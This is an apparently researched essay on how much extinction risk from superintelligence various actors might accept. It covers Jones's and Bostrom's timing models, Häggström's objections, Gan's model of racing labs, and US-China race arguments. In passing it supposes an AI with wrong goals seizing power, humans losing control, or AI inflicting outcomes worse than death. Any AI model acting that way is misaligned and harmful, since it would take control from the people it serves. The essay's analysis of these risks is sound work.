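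Houlden first allowed for 2% growth when the AI is off. With nearly log utility, 10% growth while it is on and a 1% yearly risk, this cut the best period of use from 37 years to 15. He then added a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, with an AI that brings 30% growth. The pause raised welfare only when curvature was low and either the planner discounted the future little or the pause achieved the larger reduction in risk. At best, it added 3.27% to the value of the future. In the other cases, the loss from postponing growth outweighed the gain in safety.

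Houlden also let the planner choose the length of the pause. He originally found that many planners should not pause. In August 2025 he reported that an error in his code had made it miss better solutions, and that with the error fixed, pausing is the better choice in some of those cases. His results depend heavily on how fast the risk falls during a pause, which he had to assume.

A pause also helps only if somebody uses the time to reduce the danger. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) points out that at the usual value of a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. He found that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the danger is justified in most of the cases he considered, even if future generations count for nothing.

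### Counting future generations

Extinction would also prevent future generations from being born. Jones's second model includes these people but discounts their welfare. Giving the future more weight makes the planner more cautious if AI brings only wealth. With γ at 2, the highest extinction risk the planner would accept for a singularity falls from 7.1% to 3.1% under one lower discount rate, and it approaches zero as discounting disappears.

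If AI also halves mortality, the same change in discounting has the opposite effect and raises the threshold from 30% to 91%. The planner adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives, and lower mortality with an unchanged birth rate permanently raises population growth. The planner is therefore risking the people who would exist anyway for the chance of a much larger population. Jones shows that the planner would accept a large risk even without endless population growth. If the number of births is fixed and everyone lives twice as long, twice as many people are alive at any time, and a planner who doesn't discount at all would accept a risk of up to 50%.

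These results depend on treating each additional happy life as equally valuable. The pseudonymous blogger harsimony (2024) tests that assumption in the post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*. In the version where AI doubles population growth from 1% to 2% a year, the planner accepts a 52% risk. If each addition to the population matters less than the last, as with consumption, the figure drops to 8%. Another version, which values population by its logarithm, gives 36%, but it sets today's population at 1, whose logarithm is zero. The 36% therefore means little, because humanity at its present size is worth no more in this version than an extinct one.

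Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. He admits that many people would consider extinction worse, which would lower his thresholds. *The Economics of p(doom)* suggests that this instinct evolved because a population can make up for individual deaths by having children, but not if everyone dies.

### A planner who can stop everyone

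If Jones's planner rejects the AI, the whole world goes without it and grows at 2% a year. A single company or government that rejects it may still face the same danger because of competition between developers. Jones explicitly sets aside the question of how anyone could shut AI down. His thresholds are therefore best read as the risk humanity might accept if it could decide together, rather than as predictions of what any one developer will do.

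*The Economics of p(doom)* predicts that a few political leaders and heads of AI companies will make the decision, rather than anything like this planner. It cites their public appearances and careers as signs of an exceptionally low aversion to existential risk. Their preferences would then override everyone else's. The paper therefore uses a coefficient above 1 for the planner it recommends, and a coefficient of 1 or below at least partly to represent a world in which such people choose.

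## How do ageing and impatience change the answer?

An actor can dislike risk and still accept a high chance of catastrophe, because people also die while the world waits for superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, and anyone who expects superintelligence to cure disease and ageing will count many of those deaths against delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to draw attention to the danger of AI, tries to work out how long people alive today should want to wait. He takes a person-affecting view, which here means that only the interests of existing people count.

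### Surgery and Russian roulette

Some opponents of superintelligence compare building it to Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks death for nothing. Bostrom compares it to bypass surgery. A patient with severe heart disease has a small chance of dying on any given day, but those chances add up over months. His chance of dying is much higher during surgery, but if he survives, he gains years of healthier life. He might do better to wait for a more skilful surgeon, but not for too long.

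In the simplest model, the only options are to launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, new medicine holds everyone's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives an average of roughly 1,400 more years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability p of failure, launching raises life expectancy when

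(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which means when p is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. This is the threshold 1 − R/S again, with years of life as the utilities. The exact length of the new lifespan matters little, since 400 years would still give 90%. But if AI added only 20 years, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

One reader took the model to mean that a 97% risk is acceptable. Bostrom replied that the model shows only that, under its assumptions, launching raises life expectancy at risks up to that level. He pointed out that it ignores how the gains and losses fall on different people, and that a person may value the thousandth year of life less than the fiftieth.

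### Waiting for a safer launch

The 97% also assumes that the choice is now or never. Suppose instead that the risk is 50% today and that safety research lowers it by a tenth each year. Waiting one year cuts the risk to 45%, which adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a long life. But a person with 40 years left has about a 2.5% chance of dying during that year and missing a launch that had an even chance of success. That lowers their chance of a long life by about 1.25 points, less than the 5 points gained, so it is better to wait. Once the risk has fallen to 10%, waiting another year adds only 1 point and subtracts more than 2, so it is better to launch.

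The gain and the cost balance when the risk equals

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate today (1/40), m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400) and r is the rate at which safety research lowers the risk. If the risk never falls, r is 0 and the formula gives 97% again. If it falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the threshold is 19%. The mere possibility of making AI safer takes the threshold from 97% to 19%, even for people who care only about their own lifespan.

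Faster safety progress can either lengthen or shorten the best delay. If the starting risk is 50% and falls by only 1% a year, it is best to launch at once, because waiting achieves so little. The best delay is 9.4 years if the risk falls by 10% a year, but 3.9 years if it halves every year, because the work is soon done. Someone who shares Hubinger's estimate of a starting risk of about 10% should launch immediately if the risk falls by 10% a year, but wait about a year and a half if it halves every year. Carlsmith's view that even a selfish person should want a delay of at least a few years therefore holds only if the starting risk is fairly high or waiting reduces the risk substantially.

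*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* then adds assumptions one at a time. The table gives the best delay when the risk falls by 10% a year, and each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety progress only | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% yearly discounting | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
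| Life after success is twice as good | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years have diminishing value | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

### Why impatient people may wait longer

The second row of the table adds pure time preference, which means caring less about a benefit simply because it comes later. This is separate from the chance of dying before the benefit arrives, which the model already counts. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about 5% of a year of life today.

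Impatience here favours launching superintelligence later, because a failed launch would take away the next few decades, which impatient people value almost fully, while a successful one would mostly add distant centuries, which they hardly value. Discounting at 3% a year makes the 1,400 years worth about 33 and the 40 years worth about 18. In the choice between now and never, the risk threshold falls from 97% to 44%. If the risk starts at 50% and safety research lowers it by only 1% a year, the same discounting changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years.

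Impatience can shorten the best delay, rather than lengthen it, when life after the launch is better as well as longer, because delay postpones something people want soon. With a starting risk of 50%, a yearly fall of 10% and no improvement in the quality of life, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 3% and then 5% lengthens the best delay from 10.4 years to 11.3 and 12.5. If life after success is twice as good, the same increases shorten it from 7.7 years to 6.7 and 5.7. According to Bostrom's formula, the switch comes when life after success is about 23% better than life today. Impatience could therefore lead two people with the same estimate of the danger to want different delays, a longer one if they expect AI only to lengthen life and a shorter one if they expect it to make life much better. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, however, impatience always lowers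 the threshold.

### Better lives and the thousandth year

The quality of life after success has a limited effect on when to launch. With 3% discounting and safety improving by 10% a year, even an infinitely good life would justify a risk of no more than 34% at launch, because anyone who survives another year can still get that life at a lower risk. Jones's planner, who couldn't wait, could accept risks close to 100%.

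The last row of the table assumes that each additional year of life is worth less than the one before. Bostrom uses the same family of utility functions as Jones but applies it to length of life instead of consumption, with a coefficient of 0.26 taken from health economics research. This lengthens most delays slightly. At the best time to launch, the risk is still about 21% if it has been falling by 10% a year, and about 4% if it has been halving.

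The coefficient may be too low for this purpose. It implies that a person with 40 years left would accept up to a 40% chance of dying today to have 80 years instead. Bostrom doubts that many people would accept a 50% chance of dying at once for a 50% chance of doubling their remaining life, and those who refused might well refuse a 40% chance of death too. If so, they would want to wait longer than the table suggests.

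### When to pause

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence, because researchers can then study that system. In one scenario, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first three or four months, at 25% for another year and then much more slowly. From a starting risk of 50%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, ending when progress slows. The risk is then still about 26%.

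A person can therefore want both faster development and a pause. In another scenario, the system would be ten years away at the normal pace. A planner who could hurry would build it immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 8.7 years ahead of schedule. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also lets the planner test the system during the pause and launch when the results are good enough. Depending on the scenario, testing shortens the average wait by up to two years or lengthens it by nearly as much.

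He doesn't recommend a policy on the basis of these models, partly because nobody controls the timing the way his planner does. A real pause could move development to less careful countries or turn into a permanent ban. The plan also depends on the developer stopping once the system exists, when its rivals may be only months behind.

### Age and illness

People differ widely from the average of 40 years. Putting different life expectancies into Bostrom's formula shows how widely. Everyone in the next table believes the risk is 50% today and falls by 10% a year, and nobody discounts the future.

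| Years left without superintelligence | Highest acceptable risk at launch | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 13% | 12.7 years |
| 40 | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 10 | 48% | 4 months |
| 2 | 82% | None |

These figures assume that the yearly chance of dying stays constant until the launch, which is unrealistic for any one person, and that rejuvenation works equally well for everyone. They still show that a healthy student and a terminally ill patient could agree about the danger but want launches more than a decade apart. Bostrom adds that people whose lives are poor or miserable also have reason to prefer an earlier launch, since they have less to lose.

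A government that gives extra weight to the interests of the worst off, a position known as prioritarianism, would therefore launch sooner. Bostrom offers no table for this case, and the result assumes that the worst off are people with few years left, which gives the old more weight. If they are instead the people who have lived the fewest years so far, the young get more weight and the launch should come later. Bostrom rejects this measure with an example in which a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they receive a treatment, and there is only one dose. He doesn't think the 10-year-old has the stronger claim to it.

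On another view, a life is more or less complete at about 70, so further years add little. This would favor a much later launch, because the old would gain little from it and the young could lose decades they expected to live. Bostrom thinks the view confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

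Love for other people can change when someone wants AI launched, but it may not change the average preferred date. A grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while her grandson might want an earlier one for her sake. Bostrom guesses that these wishes roughly cancel out.

### People alive now and people not yet born

An older model that Bostrom cites has the same structure, but the only goal in it is humanity's survival. It compares the danger of launching superintelligence with the danger that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys humanity first. If λ (lambda) is the yearly chance of extinction from other causes, the highest acceptable risk at launch is λ/(λ + r).

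Suppose two actors agree that the risk of launching is 50% today and falls by a tenth each year, and that humanity has a 0.1% chance each year of going extinct for some other reason. One counts only people alive now, and launches after about nine years, when the risk is 19%. The other also counts everyone who might live in the future, which philosophers call an impersonal view, so the survival of humanity matters most to her. She waits about 38 years, until the risk is below 1%.

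At the present rate, about 1.8 billion people would die in the roughly 28 years between the two launches. The first actor sees those deaths as a terrible loss to accept in order to protect people who don't exist yet. The second sees an earlier launch as adding 18 percentage points to the chance that there will never be any more people.

The first actor might care equally about all 8 billion living people. A selfish person with an average life expectancy would choose the same launch date, because a failed launch would kill him along with everyone else. Pollution is different, because a selfish polluter can leave almost all of the harm to others.

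Selfish actors do accept more risk than is good for humanity, though, because each of them faces dangers that humanity as a whole does not. Suppose a government believes that it has a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a war and that superintelligence would protect it. If it cares only about its own survival, it would accept a risk of up to about 9%, roughly nine times what someone who cares about humanity's survival would accept.

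This difference can make safety research backfire. Suppose launching the AI carries a 12% risk of human extinction, so the government holds back. Researchers then publish a technique that halves the risk, so the government launches. Humanity now faces a 6% chance of extinction, although waiting longer would have reduced the risk further.

Most people probably fall between the two moral views. In Bostrom's first timing model, where risk starts at the usual 50% and falls by 10% a year, someone willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations would wait nearly 20 years instead of 9 and launch at a risk of about 6% instead of 19%. Even a fairly small concern for the future makes a large difference, because waiting somewhat longer than the selfish optimum reduces life expectancy only slightly but reduces the risk greatly.

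### Objections to Bostrom's argument

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects above all that Bostrom's new paper leaves out future generations. Bostrom's earlier work emphasized the vast number of people who might one day live, and argued that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. Häggström suspects that readers will take the new paper as a case for rushing ahead, while Bostrom can answer that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström holds him responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis and leave the other for later.

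Bostrom told other critics that he doesn't think the person-affecting view is correct, and that he wouldn't endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and so worth studying separately. He also argued that governments act more as if they want to benefit their present citizens than as if they care equally about everyone who might ever live. His critics answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding whether there are any. One critic suggested that most politicians would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if all living people went on to have happy lives.

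The critics are right that the omission determines much of the result. The paper states its restriction plainly, and its subtitle mentions existing people. But its comparison with surgery sounds like an answer to the whole question, and a reader who remembers only that comparison will conclude more than the models support.

Häggström also thinks that most people would refuse the deal. If they were asked what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, he expects they would find the question absurd rather than answer 95%, 20%, or even 1%. He gives no survey to support this guess. Bostrom allows that people's stated preferences may differ from their interests, because they may misunderstand those interests or give the answer that sounds respectable. Häggström considers it paternalistic to act on that assumption, and particularly dangerous when a mistake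 could kill everyone.

Another reader tried to make the deal easier to judge by changing who dies. In the simplest model, as in Jones's, a 97% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people. In this example, the rest would live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second deal monstrous. Yet it leaves survivors who could have children, so anyone who cares at all about future generations should prefer it to the first. Bostrom replied that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected results are the same. He added that some people care about equal outcomes as well as equal chances, and the second deal's outcomes would be extremely unequal. His reply gives reasons to treat the two deals differently, but doesn't show that the first is acceptable.

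The surgery comparison also leaves out consent, since a heart patient decides for himself. Häggström accepts that requiring every person on Earth to consent would amount to a ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree. He complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

Several critics asked why superintelligence should be the only route to a longer life. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* examines the case where other medicine cuts the death rate to the same low level once a system is ready to launch. In the scenario where the best pause was 1.3 years, it becomes 6.3 years, or 14.9 if the discount rate is 1.5% instead of 3%. Bostrom writes that if people became confident of a 90% drop in the rate of age-related decline within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years. But he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, so his main tables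 in effect treat it as impossible. He told critics that better longevity medicine would be a good way to lengthen the ideal delay, although progress so far has been slow. He was less hopeful about cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later, because so few people have wanted it.

Finally, the models treat death as the worst outcome. Some readers feared that a few powerful people could use AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude, or that AI could inflict something worse than death. Counting such outcomes would lower the threshold. But Bostrom notes that an AI with the wrong goals might not kill everybody, so the highest acceptable chance of building one could be higher than his figures for extinction.

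### Putting off the launch forever

Bostrom's models use a constant discount rate, so a planner who chooses a date today will still agree with it when it arrives. Real people often discount hyperbolically, which means they discount the next few minutes much more steeply than the distant future. Bostrom gives the example of a swimmer who has decided to go in but hesitates at the edge of the cold water. If the swimmer's discount rate were constant, this hesitation would imply a rate of about 50% a minute. Similarly, people who had agreed to launch superintelligence in ten years might prefer to wait a little longer when the day came, and might keep postponing the launch.

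Endless postponement could also happen without any inconsistency if the people in charge are always healthy and not very old. Each generation of leaders would have decades left to live and good reason to wait, and younger leaders would replace them by the time they were old. Bostrom thinks competition between developers would probably prevent endless postponement. He considers such postponement more likely if one developer dominates, or if an international body can set the date as it likes.

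## What is being first worth, and to whom?

Developers with rivals may hurry because they want the launch to be their own, a reason Bostrom's planners lack. The value of winning is the gap between how good an actor thinks its own safe success would be and how good it thinks a rival's would be. The gap is zero for a patient who only wants a cure, because she doesn't care which company finds it. It is larger for a shareholder in one of the companies, or for a general who expects the other side to turn superintelligence into weapons.

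The gap changes an actor's acceptable-risk threshold by changing R, the worth of holding back. Suppose that whenever the actor holds back, a rival builds the AI instead and runs a probability q of catastrophe. If the rival's safe success is worth L to the actor, holding back is worth (1 − q)L, and the threshold 1 − R/S becomes

1 − (1 − q) × L/S.

The table sets S at 100 and q at 10%.

| Worth of a rival's safe success (L) | Value of winning (S − L) | Worth of holding back | Threshold |
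|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 90 | 10% |
| 60 | 40 | 54 | 46% |
| 20 | 80 | 18 | 82% |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100% |

An actor who doesn't care who wins goes ahead only if it is safer than its rival, while one who thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as extinction would accept any risk short of certain catastrophe rather than let the rival win. Formal race models represent the gap in value between winning and losing to a rival as a number called enmity. But if the rival would also hold back, L doesn't matter, and R is the value of a world without superintelligence.

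People who want to be first usually cite profit, national power, or their belief that they would be better or safer winners than anyone else.

### Profit

A company that leads the market for the most capable AI could earn far more than the runner-up. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026), the economist Li Gan tries to work out how much of the danger comes from this commercial contest. His model separates the contest from a second reason to hurry. A lab that slows down alone bears all the losses from its delay but removes only its own part of a danger that threatens every lab.

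In the model, three identical labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and the rest is used to serve customers. The race covers a "takeoff period", which starts with an AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. More capable systems are more dangerous, but safety knowledge builds up over time, so in the main version of the model, slower capabilities research lowers the total risk.

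A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three labs' businesses. If none happens, each lab keeps a business of fixed value, and one of them also wins a prize worth three times that value. Arriving a year ahead of a rival multiplies a lab's odds of beating that rival by 2.5. A lab that is a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other therefore wins the prize 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three arrive together.

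Gan then asks how much safety one more month of delay must buy before a lab will accept it. He measures safety by cumulative hazard, which is the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period. For a racing lab, the month must lower this total by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π = 0.0075 + 0.075, or about 0.083.

Here N is the number of labs (3), r is the monthly discount rate (0.0025), π is the prize's share of the industry's total value (one half), and κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning the prize (0.075). The first term is three times the discount rate because a lab acting alone removes only a third of the danger that all three would remove together. The second term is what a lab loses by giving rivals a better chance at the prize.

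Under a common rule that sets one pace for all three labs, a month's delay would be worthwhile for a risk reduction of only 0.0025. The rule removes the whole danger at once, and it doesn't change any lab's odds of being first because all three arrive together. The takeoff period lasts 18 months when the labs race and would last 69 months under the common rule.

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability | Probability of catastrophe |
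|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 75% |
| They race, but each counts its own danger in full | 3.1% | 33% |
| They choose separately, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 12% |
| A common rule sets the pace | 0.06% | 6% |

The contest's share of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule depends on which of the two forces one removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the gap. Removing it second lowers the risk from 33% to 6%, which is 39% of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65%. The order matters because the forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger it creates responds three times as strongly to the prize. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's average share falls to 44%, and the shared danger accounts for more of the gap.

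The prize is valuable to each lab but not to the labs as a group, because one of them will win it however fast they all go. By Gan's payoff formula, each lab's expected value would be more than three times as high under the common rule as in the race, mainly because the labs would be much more likely to survive. But a lab that slowed to the common rule's pace alone would be worse off. By the same formulas, its chance of the prize would fall from a third to about 1%, and its expected value would fall by about a fifth. Its two rivals would slow only from 50% to 35%, and the risk would fall to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction a common rule would achieve. Most of that smaller reduction would come from the danger that the slow lab itself no longer adds.

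Open publication would remove both reasons to hurry. If every lab immediately published its capability findings, no lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would raise the danger of the one frontier they all shared. In the model, the labs then slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan points out that real releases are late and incomplete, and that foreign rivals can read them too. A company that wanted only to end the commercial race might publish its findings, while a government worried about China would want to stop it.

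Gan calls his numbers illustrative. He takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He doesn't measure how much labs want to win. Instead, he assumes that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability and sets κ to produce that result. He therefore attributes to the commercial prize all the speed that impatience and shared danger can't explain, although patriotism or personal rivalry might have the same effect. Halving κ lowers the share spent on capability to 8% and the risk to 49%. Doubling it raises the share to its 95% maximum and the risk to 81%. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes labs settle at 50%.

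The common rule's pace, 0.06% of computing power, is also close to stopping. If the rule could delay arrival by at most a year, the lowest risk it could achieve is 47%.

The assumed danger matters most for the argument about motives, because an outsider who sees labs racing can't infer how much they value winning without also knowing how dangerous they think the race is. When the risk at full speed is below about 11.8%, impatience and the shared danger are enough to push labs past the 50% share, so a prize isn't needed to explain a fast race in the model. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is close to that threshold, and the median AI researcher's 5% to 10% is below it, but neither is an estimate of the risk during a full-speed takeoff, which Gan expects to be higher.

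### National power

Governments see a different benefit in being first. Mason reported that when President Trump dismissed the danger of extinction on 10 September 2026, he put the American lead over China at about a year. Asked in Ireland three days later whether the industry should slow down, he said he wanted to keep the lead "because whoever wins AI wins", according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He complained that critics were raising "things that won't happen", but denied that he was playing down the risks and argued that winning would help to address them. House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted some safety measures but also called losing America's edge over China a national security threat.

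Trump's remarks show that he values winning highly, but not how much risk he would accept to win, because he mostly denies the danger. Winning the race was official policy before these remarks. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration called it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win the race.

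*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) identifies four assumptions behind this position: AGI is feasible soon; whoever controls it first gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate every other country; a nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage; and some other country is already racing for it or soon will be. Someone who accepts all four will put L very low, because a rival that built AGI safely could then dominate their country.

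These assumptions support a case from national self-interest, which is separate from the moral claim that an American victory would be better for the world. One version of the moral claim is that a democracy is less likely than a dictatorship to abuse such an advantage. A Brazilian has no stake in American power as such, and would need a moral reason to accept any extra danger.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, combined the two cases in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that reportedly influenced officials in Washington. He feared that superintelligence could make an authoritarian state's rule permanent, and wrote that "the free world's very survival" was at stake. He also argued that a "healthy lead" is good for safety, because a country a year ahead, unlike one a week ahead, can spend six months making its AI safe and still finish first. He thought the United States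 could then use its lead to set up an international safety regime.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt several steps of this plan. China might start a war before the United States got far enough ahead. If it didn't, the United States would still have to intimidate China into accepting its rules, or disarm it without intolerable losses. An American monopoly could also empower a dictator at home. And the plan works only if the leading country wants to use its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would do what its makers intend.

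The United States' lead over China may also be too short. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause lasted 1.3 years, which is longer than the lead Trump claims, so the United States would have to either launch before the best moment or let China catch up.

### Better us than them

AI companies make a similar argument about themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Altman and Amodei, who have both said that a more democratic world depends on democratic countries developing AGI before authoritarian ones. A company can add that it is more careful than its competitors, including those in its own country.

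A lab that thinks its rival would use superintelligence badly sets L low, while a lab that thinks its rival is careless sets q high. A high q can justify going ahead even if the lab places no value on winning, as with the executive who stays in the race only because leaving would raise the risk.

This argument is sound if its premises hold, and the second case involves no unusual appetite for risk. But the lab has to be right that it is safer than its rivals, and although every developer in a race can believe this about itself, it can be true of at most one. The belief is also convenient, because a lab that stays in the race for safety's sake earns as much as one that stays in for profit. OpenAI has cited the race with China in arguing against particular AI regulations, including rules on copyrighted material.

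A careful lab must also consider how its presence affects the others. In Gan's model, two labs race at 11% of their computing power with a 53% risk, and a third lab raises these figures to 50% and 75%. The risk rises even though he assumes that extra labs add no danger at a given pace. His labs are identical, so the result doesn't show how much safer a newcomer would have to be to make up for the faster race.

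Racing can also make a lab less careful, even if its reason for racing was that it would be more careful than its rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems. Much safety research also consists of tests that show when a system is too dangerous to build or release, and these do little good if competition keeps the lab from stopping. Spending more on safety helps, but labs use part of the benefit to go faster. In Gan's model, when every lab's safety share rises from 5% to 25%, the labs raise their capability research from 50% to 75%. The risk falls from 75% to 54%, compared with 4% for the same safety spending under a common rule.

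### Overestimating the prize and provoking the rival

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing isn't in any country's interest, even the likely winner's. For much of the paper, they grant that AGI would bring world domination, but argue that the winner would still face serious dangers. Even if developers could make AI do what they intend, which would prevent it from seizing power for itself, a rival could still go to war to stop the winner, a small group could misuse the system, or people could gradually hand over control because competition rewards it. These dangers all lower S, the value of coming first.

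They then question whether the first country to reach AGI would dominate. Progress may come in many small steps, none of them decisive. A country at step 30 might overpower one at step 15 but not one at step 29. A large lead is also hard to keep. On a five-level scale of cybersecurity, observers generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3, which is too low to keep a determined state from stealing their models. A rival that couldn't steal a model could still sabotage the data centre. An "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, might produce a decisive lead, but it would also make it more likely that no human controlled the result.

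Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider none of these points conclusive. But if partial doubts lead a government to raise L from 20 to 60, its threshold in the first table falls from 82% to 46%.

The last part of their argument is about how the rival responds. They represent the choice between racing and holding back with payoffs, and only the order of the numbers matters. Each pair below gives one country's payoff when its rival holds back, followed by its payoff when the rival races.

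| Stage of the argument | Country holds back | Country races |
|---|---|---|
| As supporters of racing see it | 3, 0 | 4, 2 |
| After counting the dangers of racing | 3, 0 | 4, 1 |
| After doubting the prize | 3, 0 | 3, 1 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5, 0 | 3, 1 |

In the first two rows, racing is better whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that this is no longer true in the third row. Even there, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. Their case therefore depends on the last row, where each country does best by holding back if the other does. They justify the rise from 3 to 5 by citing the benefits of joint safety research and of agreements that each side can check and enforce, and perhaps of threats to disable a rival's AI project. A government that considers such agreements unworkable has no reason to accept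 the 5. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless.

They don't think anyone can be certain of this, because racing affects what the rival does. If the United States races because it expects China to, China may decide it must race too. In 2025 they did not yet see a real race, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were free to download.

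In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still found it far from clear that the United States and China were racing, and noted that the United States had allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They wrote that China was not obviously talking or acting in public as if it wanted to reach superintelligence first, and cited a *Nature* article about its plan to lead the world in regulating AI. They also quoted the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that people associated with the United States had constructed almost all of the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence. Two of the three had written the 2025 paper, so this is not an independent check on its findings. A secret Chinese program would also leave little trace in public statements, and they cite an October 2025 NBC News report with the headline that China is "starting to talk about AI superintelligence".

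### Being first as a means and as an end

Someone who wants to be first as a means to something else can be swayed by evidence about China's plans or the benefits of winning. A government that races to avoid domination should stop if it learns that its rival has stopped and can't restart in secret. It should also care less about winning if a small lead turns out to bring no decisive advantage. A lab that races because it believes it is safer than its competitors should drop out if one of them proves safer. Someone who wants their country, company or ideology to come first for its own sake would have no reason to stop in any of these cases.

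The two attitudes can look the same, especially when the stakes seem highest. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI because falling behind a rival seems unbearable, much as some people in the Cold War said "Better dead than Red". One such official might fear tyranny, and would worry less if he learned that the rival couldn't impose it. Another might find a world led by the rival intolerable even if his own country stayed free. Both would set L near zero today and accept almost any risk.

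Public statements rarely settle which attitude a person has. "Whoever wins AI wins" doesn't include a reason for winning, although Trump also claimed that winning would make the risks easier to handle. Altman and Musk publicly agreed when Amodei called for the industry to slow down. This suggests that all three want to be first at least partly because they fear what happens if someone else is, but a person who simply wanted to be first could also support the proposal, since the leader stays ahead if every company slows by the same amount. Asking each of them whether he would accept a slowdown that let a rival catch up would reveal more.

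## Do status and personal rivalry matter?

A person has a status motive if they care about their rank apart from anything else success would bring. They would want to come first even if a rival would build the same AI just as safely and use it in the same way. Status could explain why a billionaire would accept a risk that extra consumption can't justify in Jones's model, since he may still badly want to beat another billionaire.

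### Goods that only one person can have

In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch called things like first place positional goods, because their value depends on other people not having them. Economic growth can give every family a refrigerator but not the best view in town. Hirsch compared the contest for such goods to a crowd watching a parade. One person can see better by standing on tiptoe, but if everyone does it, they all get sore feet without seeing any better.

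The economist Robert Frank has written about how wasteful these contests can be, using an example about safety that he took from Thomas Schelling. Ice hockey players who are free to choose may skate without helmets because seeing and hearing a little better gives them a slight edge. Once every player does this, the edge is gone but the head injuries remain, so the same players may support a rule requiring helmets.

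AI is only partly a positional good. Everyone could share its medical benefits, but only one team can have the glory of building the first superintelligence.

### Adding status to the threshold

Suppose the head of a lab expects that if she holds back, a rival will build superintelligence without hurrying, with a 5% probability of catastrophe. If she races, she will build it first, but the probability will be 10%. She values safe success at 100, whoever achieves it, and catastrophe at 0. Holding back is therefore worth 95 to her and racing 90, so she holds back. Her acceptable-risk threshold for racing is 5%.

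Now suppose she also gains k points if she comes first and loses k points if the rival does, provided humanity survives. Racing is worth (1 − p)(100 + k) and holding back is worth 0.95 × (100 − k). Her threshold becomes

1 − 0.95 × (100 − k)/(100 + k).

| Weight of status (k) | Worth of holding back | Worth of racing at p = 10% | Threshold | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0 | 90.0 | 5% | Holds back |
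| 2 | 93.1 | 91.8 | 9% | Holds back |
| 5 | 90.3 | 94.5 | 14% | Races |
| 10 | 85.5 | 99.0 | 22% | Races |

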